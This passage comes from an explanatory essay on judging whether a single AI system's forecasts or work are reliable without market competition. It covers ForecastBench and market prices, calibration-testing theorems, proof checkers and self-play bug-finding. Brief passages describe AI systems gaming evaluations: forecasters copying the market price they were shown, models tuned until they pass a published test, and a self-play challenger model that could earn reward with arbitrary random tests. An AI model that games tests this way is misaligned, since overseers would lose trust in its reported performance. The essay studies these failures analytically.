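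From April 8 to June 8, 2026, one frozen version of the agent played on the game's public ladder. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or about 82%. By September 20, the agent had won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time.

Unlike KataGo's training, the ladder allowed free entry for new ideas. Opponents could try any plan they liked and the agent couldn't adapt, so a player who found a dependable trick should have started winning most of their games. Straka and colleagues list 24 opponents who played the agent at least ten times during the two months, and none has a winning record. The closest won 9 of 21. Mithraaaa played 249 games in that period and won 65. The two highest-rated humans played the same version another 15 times after the two months ended and won three.

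No lasting exploit seems to have appeared, so self-play evidently doesn't always leave a weakness that good players will find within a few months. But KataGo would have passed the same test, because people used it for about three years without finding the ring attack. Straka and colleagues don't report training an adversary against their agent, and 249 games are very few compared with what such a program could play.

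The agent's rank also shows little about the errors it makes. It lost about a quarter of its games to Mithraaaa. Some of those losses must be bad luck, since each player has to guess what the other is hiding, but a win-loss record doesn't show which losses were bad luck and which came from mistakes that Mithraaaa predicted.

When an earlier Generals.io agent trained by self-play was rewarded only for wins and losses, its developers reported that it settled into an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit. They fixed this by also rewarding progress during the game. Straka and colleagues trained for longer and didn't need the extra reward.

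The developers deployed a version that averaged the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, instead of using only the latest weights, and this may have made the agent harder to exploit. They suspect that the average keeps some of the replies to older opponents that the current network no longer meets. Other developers preserve such replies more directly, by training against a league of specialized opponents. After the early part of training, the averaged version was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games between them. This comparison was between two closely related versions, so it doesn't show how the agent would do against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. The training code and simulator are public, so other researchers could run that test.

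## AI forecasters measured against market prices

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison between a lone system and a market than any board game does, because both put a probability on the same event and can be scored against the outcome. If an AI forecaster is efficient relative to the market, knowing the market price shouldn't help anyone improve on the AI's forecast. The same test applies to the market with the roles reversed.

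Market prices are a demanding but imperfect standard. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Level with the best human forecasters

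The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters with 500 questions in each round. A program generates half of the questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called *market questions*, come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. ForecastBench compares the AI forecasters with the median forecast of a group of *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

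In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the benchmark could no longer distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

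The institute tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to establish a difference in accuracy, but they don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

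The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the newer AI systems have answered different questions, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute warns that this gets less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, and that teams usually do better. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) still cited the July finding on November 19.

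Metaculus tests its human forecasters each season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against a team of ten professionals, where 0 would be a tie. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Four professionals still ranked above every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

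A team of all 274 bots did much worse, at −12.08. Metaculus lets new bots in, as a market lets in new traders, but this team included the weak bots too. In a market, those bots would have lost money and, with it, most of their influence on the price.

Even if the bots' overall score exactly matched the professionals', that wouldn't show that the bots were efficient relative to the professionals. Each group might be better on different subjects, so its forecasts could predict some of the other's errors.

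### A price in the prompt

Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price for every market question before they answer. The superforecasters saw it too, and some of their written explanations mention it. A system's good score could therefore reflect its own forecasting skill or just the accuracy of the price it started from.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tried to separate the two. This August forum post analyses ForecastBench's public data, which included 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. The analysis works as follows:

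1. ForecastBench records each question's market price on the day it builds the question set. Forecasts are due ten days later.
2. Once the event resolves, ForecastBench takes the squared error of the forecast and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market.
3. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus averaged these results. Repeatedly drawing random samples from the entry's questions then showed how much the average could vary by luck.

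After correction for 527 tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries might have had no real advantage or disadvantage. If so, about two of them would have appeared significantly better by chance without the correction.

Only two forecasters beat the market, Cassi's system by 0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction for multiple comparisons because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. The argument is good in the case of the superforecasters, whom the institute chose before they had made any forecasts. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high position on the same leaderboard.

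The test compared the 442 entries with the market price on the due date, which was newer than the price ForecastBench gave them in the prompt. Where both prices are known, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so an entry that copied the price in its prompt would have scored about 0.0076 worse than the newer price. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price they were shown, although Dominus describes them as worse than it. The newer price is still a reasonable standard for systems with search tools, which could have looked it up.

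### What copying is worth

Dominus also calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price it was shown, unchanged. ForecastBench publishes its results as a *Brier Index*, which is (1 − √*B*) × 100, where *B* is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Higher is better, and always answering 50% gives 50 points.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
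| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The shown price, copied | 70.9 |
| The due-date price, copied | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline rows come from ForecastBench, which runs its own models twice on identical questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Including the price improved the score in 29 of 30 such pairs of runs, by a median of 15.7 points. But the models would have scored better still by repeating the price, so on average their own reasoning made their forecasts worse.

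A score of 68 is more usefully compared with 70.9, the score for adding nothing, than with 50. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored 70.9 or lower and 69 scored higher, some possibly by luck.

We can't tell how many systems copy market prices. In an earlier ForecastBench result that Good Judgment cites, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus found nine forecast sets with correlations above 0.99, and an anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts. But a good independent forecaster would also agree with a good market most of the time, especially because half of the questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

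### Forecasting without the price

The baseline models do poorly without the price partly because they lack the tools that other entries use to find news. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models under similar conditions, giving them only the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the more recent half of the questions, four older Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall fraction of Yes results as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.216.

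Even this small advantage may be overstated. The recent questions resolved from June 30, 2025 on, and three of the four models had training data from after that date, which may have included some of the answers.

Old information doesn't explain the whole gap between such models and a market. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models' forecasts with prices on Manifold, a play-money market, from the day each model's training data ended, so neither side could use later news. The models' Brier scores were still 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's.

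Search makes AI forecasters much more accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater in which ten agents separately search the news and make a forecast. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. In August 2025 the researchers tested the system on markets that were still open, without showing it prices. On the 64 markets that soon closed, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while the market's was 0.111. The sample is too small to show that the system beat the market, but the system couldn't have found the answers online, because nobody knew them yet.

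The system's last step corrects for language models' known tendency to hedge, for example by giving 60% when 85% would be right. Alur and colleagues multiply the logarithm of the odds by about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. On one set of ForecastBench questions, this lowered the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. They took the multiplier from earlier research instead of fitting it to these questions. Someone who knew that models hedge could therefore have improved the uncorrected forecasts without knowing anything about the events, so those forecasts weren't efficient relative to that knowledge.

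### Combining the forecast with the price

An AI's forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. We can test for this by combining the two forecasts and checking whether the combination is more accurate than the price alone.

Let *m* be the price, *f* the AI's forecast and *y* the outcome. A mixture that moves a fraction *w* of the way from the price to the AI's forecast is *m* + *w*(*f* − *m*), and its Brier score is:

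Brier score of the price − 2*wC* + *w*²*D*

The score is lowest when *w* = *C*/*D*, where *C* is the average of (*y* − *m*)(*f* − *m*) and *D* is the average of (*f* − *m*)². If the price is efficient relative to someone who can see the AI's forecast, its errors average zero whatever the AI forecasts, so *C* is zero and the best mixture is the price alone.

Alur and colleagues ran this test on 322 heavily traded markets about politics, economics and technology, sampling each market on five dates. The market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.111 against the AI's 0.126. But the best mixture of the two scored 0.106 and gave the AI a weight of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47), so these prices weren't efficient relative to the AI.

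We can also work out how much the AI and the market disagreed. Setting *w* to 1 gives the AI's own score, so the gap of 0.015 between its score and the market's equals *D* − 2*C*. Since *C* is 0.33*D*, *D* is about 0.045, and its square root gives a typical disagreement of about 21 percentage points. If the market price was 50% and the AI's forecast was 71%, the best estimate would have been about 57%.

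These events had already happened when Alur and colleagues ran the test, so the AI might have found an answer in an article with the wrong date. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Their automatic checker caught 16 of the 25 leaks in a hand-reviewed sample. On ForecastBench questions, they replaced the forecast with 50% wherever the checker had raised at least five warnings, and the Brier score worsened by only 0.0007. The mixture's improvement was much larger, about 0.005, but it was measured on a different set of questions.

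*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports that combining the market's probability with a language model's forecast also improved predictions in *mention markets*, where people bet on whether a speaker will use a particular word.

On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues got a different result. The AI scored 0.075 and the price 0.097 (lower is better), and mixing the price into the AI's forecast didn't help. But the AI had already seen the price in those runs, and without it scored 0.085. So the price contained information that the AI hadn't found by searching, and the AI had used that information before the mixing began. Their conclusion that the price added no further information therefore doesn't mean the AI was efficient relative to the market.

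The AI may have beaten these prices more easily because the markets were weaker. Nobody stakes real money on Manifold or Metaculus, so participants have less reason to look for errors.

### Turning forecasts into money

Even if prices aren't efficient relative to an AI, the AI may not make money by trading, because a trader also has to know how much to trust its own forecast.

Suppose the AI estimates a 71% chance for the contract priced at $0.50, and the true chance is 57%. The AI is right that the contract is too cheap, but if it sizes its bets by the Kelly rule using 71%, it will typically have about half its money left after 20 such bets. If it uses 57% instead, it will typically be about 22% ahead. An AI can therefore spot real errors in a market and still lose money by overestimating their size.

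Early trading results were poor. *Prediction Arena* (2026) let language models trade real money on prediction markets. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) gives the results for six frontier models that each started with $10,000 on Kalshi, an American prediction market. All six lost between 16% and 31% over 57 days. These results are from early 2026 or before, so they may not apply to current systems.

We can't tell from the losses how much came from bad forecasts and how much from bad trading. Fees matter as well. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed past trading on Kalshi and found that agents that trade too readily can underperform because of transaction costs and contracts that settle against them.

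Some companies report much better results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes meeting a startup founder at a prediction market conference who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them, but these are the makers' own claims. They are also subject to survivorship bias, since people whose bots lost everything have less reason to attend the conference and talk about it.

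Luck is a better explanation for the 25% gain than for the $2 million. If prices are fair, a trader with no skill can have up to an 80% chance of gaining 25% by accepting a 20% chance of losing everything. But no strategy has more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million at fair prices. If the founder's figures are right and the money came from trading, some of Kalshi's prices were probably badly wrong.

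The founder didn't expect to repeat the feat because the AI had already taken the easy money available on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were starting to compete. In a thin market, a trader may be able to stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. Kalshi's prices may have been inefficient relative to this AI at first and become much less so because the AI traded on them.

### Borrowed corrections

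Most AI forecasters aren't efficient relative to someone who knows only the current market price, because that person can usually improve on the AI's answer by giving the price instead. Cassi's system may be an exception. But even busy markets weren't efficient relative to a good AI in 2025. Someone who sees both forecasts may be able to predict some errors in each.

An AI that reads market prices benefits from the market's error correction. When an informed trader pushes up the price of a contract on whether a bill will pass, an AI that consults the price raises its forecast too, even though it didn't discover that the price was too low. Its accuracy depends partly on people who research the bill and risk money on what they find.

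An AI that relies on market prices can copy the market's mistakes. Good Judgment describes a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. In explaining one forecast, the AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Its matching the market is therefore weak evidence of independent skill, and if traders had overreacted to alarming news, the AI would probably have overreacted too.

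If everyone used an AI that reads the market price and nobody did fresh research, the price would contain no new information for the AI, which is the problem Grossman and Stiglitz described. AI traders can help solve it by doing research and betting on the results. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that by August 2026 bots held half of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. But as more bots trade, the market price increasingly reflects the work of competing AIs, so a single AI that reads the price also relies on their corrections.

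Many important questions have no market price for an AI to use. Prediction markets offer few contracts on *conditional forecasts*, which estimate what would happen if, say, a government adopted a certain policy. Such a forecast can be checked only if the government adopts the policy. Alexander reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

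AI forecasters may also be weak at predicting progress in AI. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. Some experts doubt there is a lasting bias. If there is, anyone who knows the record could improve on both groups' forecasts by expecting faster progress.

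## How an outsider could tell that a lone system is efficient

A lone system could be efficient relative to everyone who uses it, and they might still have no good reason to believe so. A liquid market provides evidence of its efficiency because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it at any time, using any method, without revealing that method. If thousands of people have tried for years and few have earned more than luck would explain, the price probably has few errors that those people could predict. The risk of losing money also discourages frivolous attempts, so most failures are evidence that the price is hard to beat.

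An outsider judging the wheat forecaster has only its past forecasts and the harvests that followed. Economists and statisticians have studied how much anyone can learn about a forecaster from such a record, and many of their results are discouraging.

### Calibrated but useless

Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, and a second gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated. Foster and Hart use this example in *Calibeating* (2022) to argue that testers should look at the Brier score, which is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

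The Brier score is the sum of two parts, both calculated by grouping days that had the same forecast. The *calibration score* is the average squared gap between a group's forecast and how often it rained in that group. The *refinement score* is the variance of the weather within the groups, so it is low when a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. If it rains on every odd day and no even day, someone who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days has a calibration score of 0.0625 and a refinement score of 0. That forecaster is badly calibrated but still far more useful than one who always says 50%.

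An outsider can also easily repair poor calibration. Foster and Hart prove that if you replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast, you lower the Brier score in the long run by at least the calibration score, whatever the weather.

Good calibration, however, can hide both knowledge and ignorance. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an expert can pass a calibration test with forecasts that are less informative than they could be. If it rains on 30% of days, for example, the neighbour with the barometer could say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated.

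### Passing a test while knowing nothing

The forecaster who always said 50% had to know how often it rains. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can get as close to perfect calibration as they like, on any sequence of wet and dry days, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a later survey, gives a short proof in the form of a game. Nature picks the weather for a fixed number of days. The forecaster picks a forecasting rule and loses an amount equal to the calibration score. Either player may randomize.

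1. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any odds it will use. The forecaster could work out the true chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest percentage point and announce it. Over enough days, the calibration score would almost certainly be tiny.
2. The minimax theorem covers finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If you can get a certain average result whenever your opponent announces a strategy first, then you have a randomized strategy that gets the same result without the announcement.
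3. So some randomized rule keeps the forecaster's expected calibration score low against every possible sequence of weather.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this argument beyond calibration to any test that passes or fails a forecaster after a fixed number of days and is unlikely to fail an *informed* one, meaning one who states the true chances. If the test passes informed forecasters 95% of the time, whatever the true chances are, then someone who knows only the test can also pass it 95% of the time, on every sequence of outcomes.

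A one-day test shows why. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain, the tester can't fail them when it rains, because that would fail a truthful forecaster half the time when the chance really is 50%. The tester can't fail them for a dry day either, so everyone who says 50% must pass. Longer tests fail for a similar reason. Whatever probabilities govern the weather, a forecaster who was told them and repeated them would be telling the truth, and the tester has promised to pass truthful forecasters.

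Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, removed the deadline, so the tester may go on collecting data for as long as they like. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The test rejects an informed forecaster with probability at most *ε*, whatever process produces the data.
- The verdict depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made, and not on what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.
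- The forecaster knows the test or, if the tester chooses among several at random, knows the odds.

An ignorant forecaster can then pass with a probability as close to 1 − *ε* as they like. Shmaya proved a similar result for all *Borel* tests of forecasts and outcomes, which include practically any rule a tester could write down.

A large fine for failing the test doesn't deter ignorant forecasters without also deterring informed ones. Suppose the fine is $1 million and the test wrongly fails 1% of informed forecasters. An informed forecaster will want a fee of at least $10,000 to take part. By Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem, any fee above $10,000 is also enough to attract an ignorant forecaster, even one who assumes the worst about the data.

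### Ignorance and efficiency

A record can still support the presumption of efficiency, because these theorems concern whether a forecaster knows the true chances. Relative efficiency is a weaker condition that requires only that a given observer cannot predict the forecaster's errors.

Suppose a tester checks for every pattern that the agronomist could notice, and a forecaster that knows little about wheat passes all the checks by clever randomizing. In the long run, the agronomist couldn't have made steady money by betting on any of those patterns, so with respect to them the forecaster is still efficient relative to the agronomist. Defensive forecasting relies on the same fact.

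A system that passes its tests can still fail when an observer checks it against a pattern or a piece of news that the tester left out. If an event happens every other day, a forecaster who always gives it a 50% chance passes a simple calibration test but fails when odd and even days are checked separately. So how strongly a clean record supports a claim of efficiency depends on who chose the tests and whether the forecaster could prepare for them.

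Markets do well here because traders don't publish their methods in advance. Olszewski and Sandroni show that their third condition can't simply be dropped, because whatever strategy an ignorant forecaster adopts, some test of the permitted kind will almost certainly catch it on some sequence of outcomes. Keeping the test secret isn't enough if the forecaster knows which tests might be used and the probability of each, because they can prepare for the whole mixture. The tester needs checks that the forecaster didn't anticipate, and a market gets these because new traders are free to enter.

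### Testing forecasters against each other

A forecaster is somewhat easier to test when it has a rival. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, look at the periods in which one forecaster gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster must be wrong.

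Their *cross-calibration* test checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts that keeps recurring. This comes very close to testing for relative efficiency. If unemployment rises in 35% of the periods when one forecaster says 40% and the other says 30%, both fail, and each could have improved by taking the other's forecast into account.

In the formal version, forecasters choose simultaneously from a fixed set of probability ranges and can see all past outcomes and forecasts. An informed forecaster passes with probability 1, whatever the rivals do. If an informed forecaster is present, an ignorant one fails with probability 1 for all but a topologically small set of possible true processes, though that set can still contain the process that actually produces the data. There is also no fixed limit on how long the test may take.

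*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) assumes that one of two forecasters is informed, which lets the tester fix the number of rounds beforehand. For each forecaster, the test multiplies the probabilities they gave to what happened, and it picks the one with the larger product. After the fixed number of rounds, it will probably pick the informed forecaster, unless the other's forecasts were close to the true probabilities in nearly every round.

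To see what the rival adds, suppose that each morning Nature tosses a fair coin to set the chance of rain at either 90% or 10%. A lone forecaster who says 50% every day is telling the truth about the two steps combined, so a fair test has to pass them. Now add a rival who sees the coin. In a typical run of 20 days, the weather that the rival thinks likelier comes on 18. The rival's product is then 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², about 1,600 times the other forecaster's 0.5²⁰. (Ann's wealth grew relative to Bob's by the same arithmetic, so this test is selection by losses without the money.)

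### When none of them knows

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test always picks a winner, even if neither forecaster knows anything. Like selection by losses, it may therefore find only the less mistaken of the two. In *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*, Sandroni and Olszewski (2009) studied tests that reliably select an informed forecaster if there is one. If no forecaster is informed, each can still produce forecasts that pass, without coordinating with the others and whatever the data turn out to be.

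Feinberg and Stewart avoid this problem with a stricter version of cross-calibration, in which the probability ranges don't touch. Under this test, no two ignorant forecasters can both have a positive chance of passing, except on a topologically small set of outcome sequences. However, the test fails some informed forecasters, such as one whose true probabilities approach the boundary of a range without reaching it. A single ignorant forecaster can also pass if it knows the others' strategies.

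The strict test works only if the forecasters randomize independently, because forecasters who can coordinate their random choices can act as a single forecaster and pass together. This is a problem for copies of a single model, since whoever runs them can coordinate them completely. If the copies always give the same forecast, cross-calibration reduces to ordinary calibration, so the extra copies add nothing to the test.

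A rival whose forecasts are known in advance is also less useful. Foster and Vohra's survey points out that if a forecaster knows the rival's method and how the tester will compare them, the comparison is just another known test. An AI that sees the market price before answering, as in ForecastBench, similarly knows its rival's forecast in advance.

### Which assumptions can a tester give up?

The impossibility results place no limits on the process that generates outcomes. Testers often know something about that process, but only some kinds of knowledge help. Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem still holds if the true chance always lies between 20% and 80%, because any mixture of such chances lies in the same range. It no longer holds if the true chance is always either below 40% or above 60%, because an ignorant forecaster would want to hedge by saying 50%, which the tester knows is never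 right.

Questions with fixed answers allow the strictest test. A mathematical statement is either true or false, so the tester can require the right answer, which a system can't reliably give by randomizing between Yes and No. A machine-checked proof is therefore much harder to fake than a calibrated forecast.

Other restrictions suit questions that involve chance. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) presents a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. It applies to processes in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability, such as repeated flips of a coin whose bias nobody knows. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012) ask the expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Nobody can game this test if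 theories must come from a class whose patterns can be learned from data.

A tester can also accept the risk of failing some informed forecasters. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, uses a likelihood test that depends on the tester's own prior beliefs and fails informed experts in cases where the tester would soon have learned the true chances anyway. This test is sensible for someone deciding whether to pay for an AI's forecasts, but it is less suitable for judging efficiency, since an AI that only ties with a good baseline might have no predictable errors.

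Another way to keep ignorant forecasters from gaming a test is to ask for the whole theory at the start, including what the forecaster would predict after every possible history. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes such a test. No human expert could write all those forecasts down, but a frozen AI comes fairly close to being a complete theory of this kind. A tester can give copies of it thousands of imaginary histories and record the answers before the real events happen. The known tests are impractical, though, and can take an extremely long time to catch an ignorant forecaster.

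A forecaster's computing power also affects what passing a test shows. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which ordinary computers are thought unable to do efficiently. They conclude that we should be suspicious when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. This concern applies to most tests of large AI systems, because the tests are far simpler than the systems.

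The theorems also assume a forecaster who is trying to pass the test, and a wheat model may not have been designed to do that. But a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a published test can produce the same result without meaning to cheat. Passing a test that wasn't used in development is much better evidence.

### A record worth having

A useful record for a forecaster like the wheat model would consist of predictions published before the events. Somebody other than the developer should choose the questions, and every forecast should count, so that the developer can't drop the failures. The record should also cover one fixed version of the system, because forecasts from an earlier version are weaker evidence about its replacement.

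It takes many forecasts to rule out even simple errors. Suppose events that the AI puts at 70% happen 60% of the time. After about 84 such forecasts, the expected shortfall is two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the events happen 68% of the time, reaching that threshold takes about 2,100 forecasts.

Errors about rare events are even harder to detect. If an AI assigns a 0.1% probability to events that really have a 2% chance, there is a 55% chance that none of the first 30 will happen and its record will look perfect. Foster and Vohra describe the same problem with fund managers, who can look good for years by taking risks that rarely go wrong but are ruinous when they do.

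A Brier score also means little alone, because the tester doesn't know how low it could have been. This is Fama's joint-hypothesis problem again. Foster and Vohra therefore recommend using such scores to compare forecasters, not to validate one. Even the comparison can depend on the scoring rule, and *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose ranking changes between two rules that both reward honest probabilities. The tester should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

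The comparison group should include novices as well as experts, because everyone looks skilled on easy questions. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* explains that if a test doesn't separate the two groups, either the experts aren't really experts or the test is a poor one, and that without novices the tester can't detect the problem.

Open challenges come closest to the constant testing that traders give market prices. A developer could publish an AI's harvest forecasts and offer a prize to anyone who submits a rule that improves them, such as "subtract 9% after wet springs". The developer would then score each rule on later harvests. If 1,000 people submit useless rules, about 50 will appear to work by chance at the usual 5% significance level, so winners would have to repeat their success on new forecasts.

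If nobody claims a prize for finding a system's errors, how much we learn depends on how much searching the prize encouraged, because errors that cost more to find than the prize is worth would remain. The rules of the challenge also limit which errors people can find. A challenge that allows ten questions per person wouldn't have exposed KataGo's weakness to the ring attack, which a program found by practising at length against a frozen copy of KataGo.

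### Why the record stays in its own field

Like training data, a test record is limited to the conditions it covers. If the wheat model has been tested only after dry springs, even a thousand good forecasts are almost no evidence of how well it will do after a wet one.

Researchers who rely on human experts take a similar view. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes a method that weights experts by their performance on test questions from their own field. We have at least some experience of which skills go together in people, but an AI's skills may combine differently, as KataGo's mistakes with rings show. To use an AI's record in one field as evidence of its skill in another, a tester would need evidence that success in the first has predicted success in the second for systems of the same kind.

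Advice about decisions is harder to check than forecasts, because we see only the outcome of the option somebody chose. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* examines whether an outside observer can eventually identify which of two people knows more, a decision-maker or an adviser who may disagree. A suitable scoring test can identify the better-informed one if they choose at the same time, but no scoring test can if one responds after seeing the other's choice. An AI that comments on plans its users have already made could therefore advise them for years without its record showing whether it knew better than they did.

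## What could do the work of competition

A record of test results can show a single AI's errors without correcting any of them. In a market, a single trade rewards the person who noticed an error and moves the price, and later gains and losses determine who has influence next time. Outside a market, someone has to build a substitute for each of these functions and a way to bring in new ideas.

### Proofs that a program can check

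Mathematics has the best substitute for competition. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If a step fails, the program identifies it, and the author can try again. Because the program only applies these rules, the author's wrong hunches don't affect the result.

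With a sound checker, accepted proofs can be reliable even if the system that writes them usually fails. Suppose only one in a thousand of a system's attempted proofs is valid, and a language model judging them accepts 90% of the valid proofs and 1% of the invalid ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 90 valid proofs and 999 invalid ones, so most of the accepted proofs are invalid even though it judges about 99% of the attempts correctly. Lean would accept only the 100 valid proofs, so the failed attempts would waste computing time but wouldn't produce false theorems.

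A single system can be reliable without competition where its work can be checked mechanically. An early example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Lean checked every step, so no rival system had to look for mistakes in the proofs.

But Lean can't check whether a formal statement captures the question people meant to ask. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a mistake there could have led AlphaProof to prove the wrong theorem. Lean also can't check what a theorem implies in practice. Suppose an AI finds a new attack on an encryption method and proves in Lean how many steps the attack takes. Cryptographers would still have to work out whether the attack threatens the systems people use. They would also have to forecast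 whether somebody will improve it, and no proof checker could verify that forecast.

A proof checker also doesn't detect missed opportunities. If a system spends a month on an approach that an expert could see was hopeless, it has made a predictable error in choosing its work, even though every line it publishes may still be correct.

### Tests written by the system being tested

Program tests are less strict because they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A function that sorts a thousand sample lists correctly may still fail on an empty one. But tests are quick and mechanical, so a system can learn from them without a human judge.

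Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a single model as both a *challenger*, which inserted bugs into real software and supplied tests that exposed them, and a *solver*, which tried to repair them. The researchers ran the tests to confirm that they passed on the original code and that some failed on the code with the bug. They also restored the test files before grading each repair, so the solver couldn't pass by editing the tests. The model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real software problems, and did better than a version trained on human-written problem descriptions.

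The challenger's reward was 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the fraction of the solver's attempts that fixed the bug, or −0.8 if all or none of them did. With eight attempts, a bug fixed once gave the challenger 0.775 and a bug fixed seven times gave it −0.575. The challenger therefore did best with bugs that the solver could fix roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time.

A challenger can earn this reward without teaching the solver anything. It could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the solver does. If the rules forbid randomness, it could calculate an equally arbitrary result from the text of the solver's code. Wei and colleagues call this a dominant challenger. A "tunnel-vision" challenger sets genuine problems but varies only one thing, such as the length of the numbers in a multiplication. It makes the numbers longer as the solver improves, which keeps the success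 rate the same, but the solver never practises anything else.

This part of the paper is theoretical, and the model in the experiments kept improving. But its search for bugs could still become narrow. When the researchers asked for bugs without detailed guidance, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes. They recommend basing the challenges on a large variety of real code and stopping self-play before the challenger learns its best strategy.

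The problem arises because this challenger gains by keeping the solver's success rate low, whereas a Go opponent gains only by winning. Traders usually can't gain this way, because they don't control the event that settles the bet.

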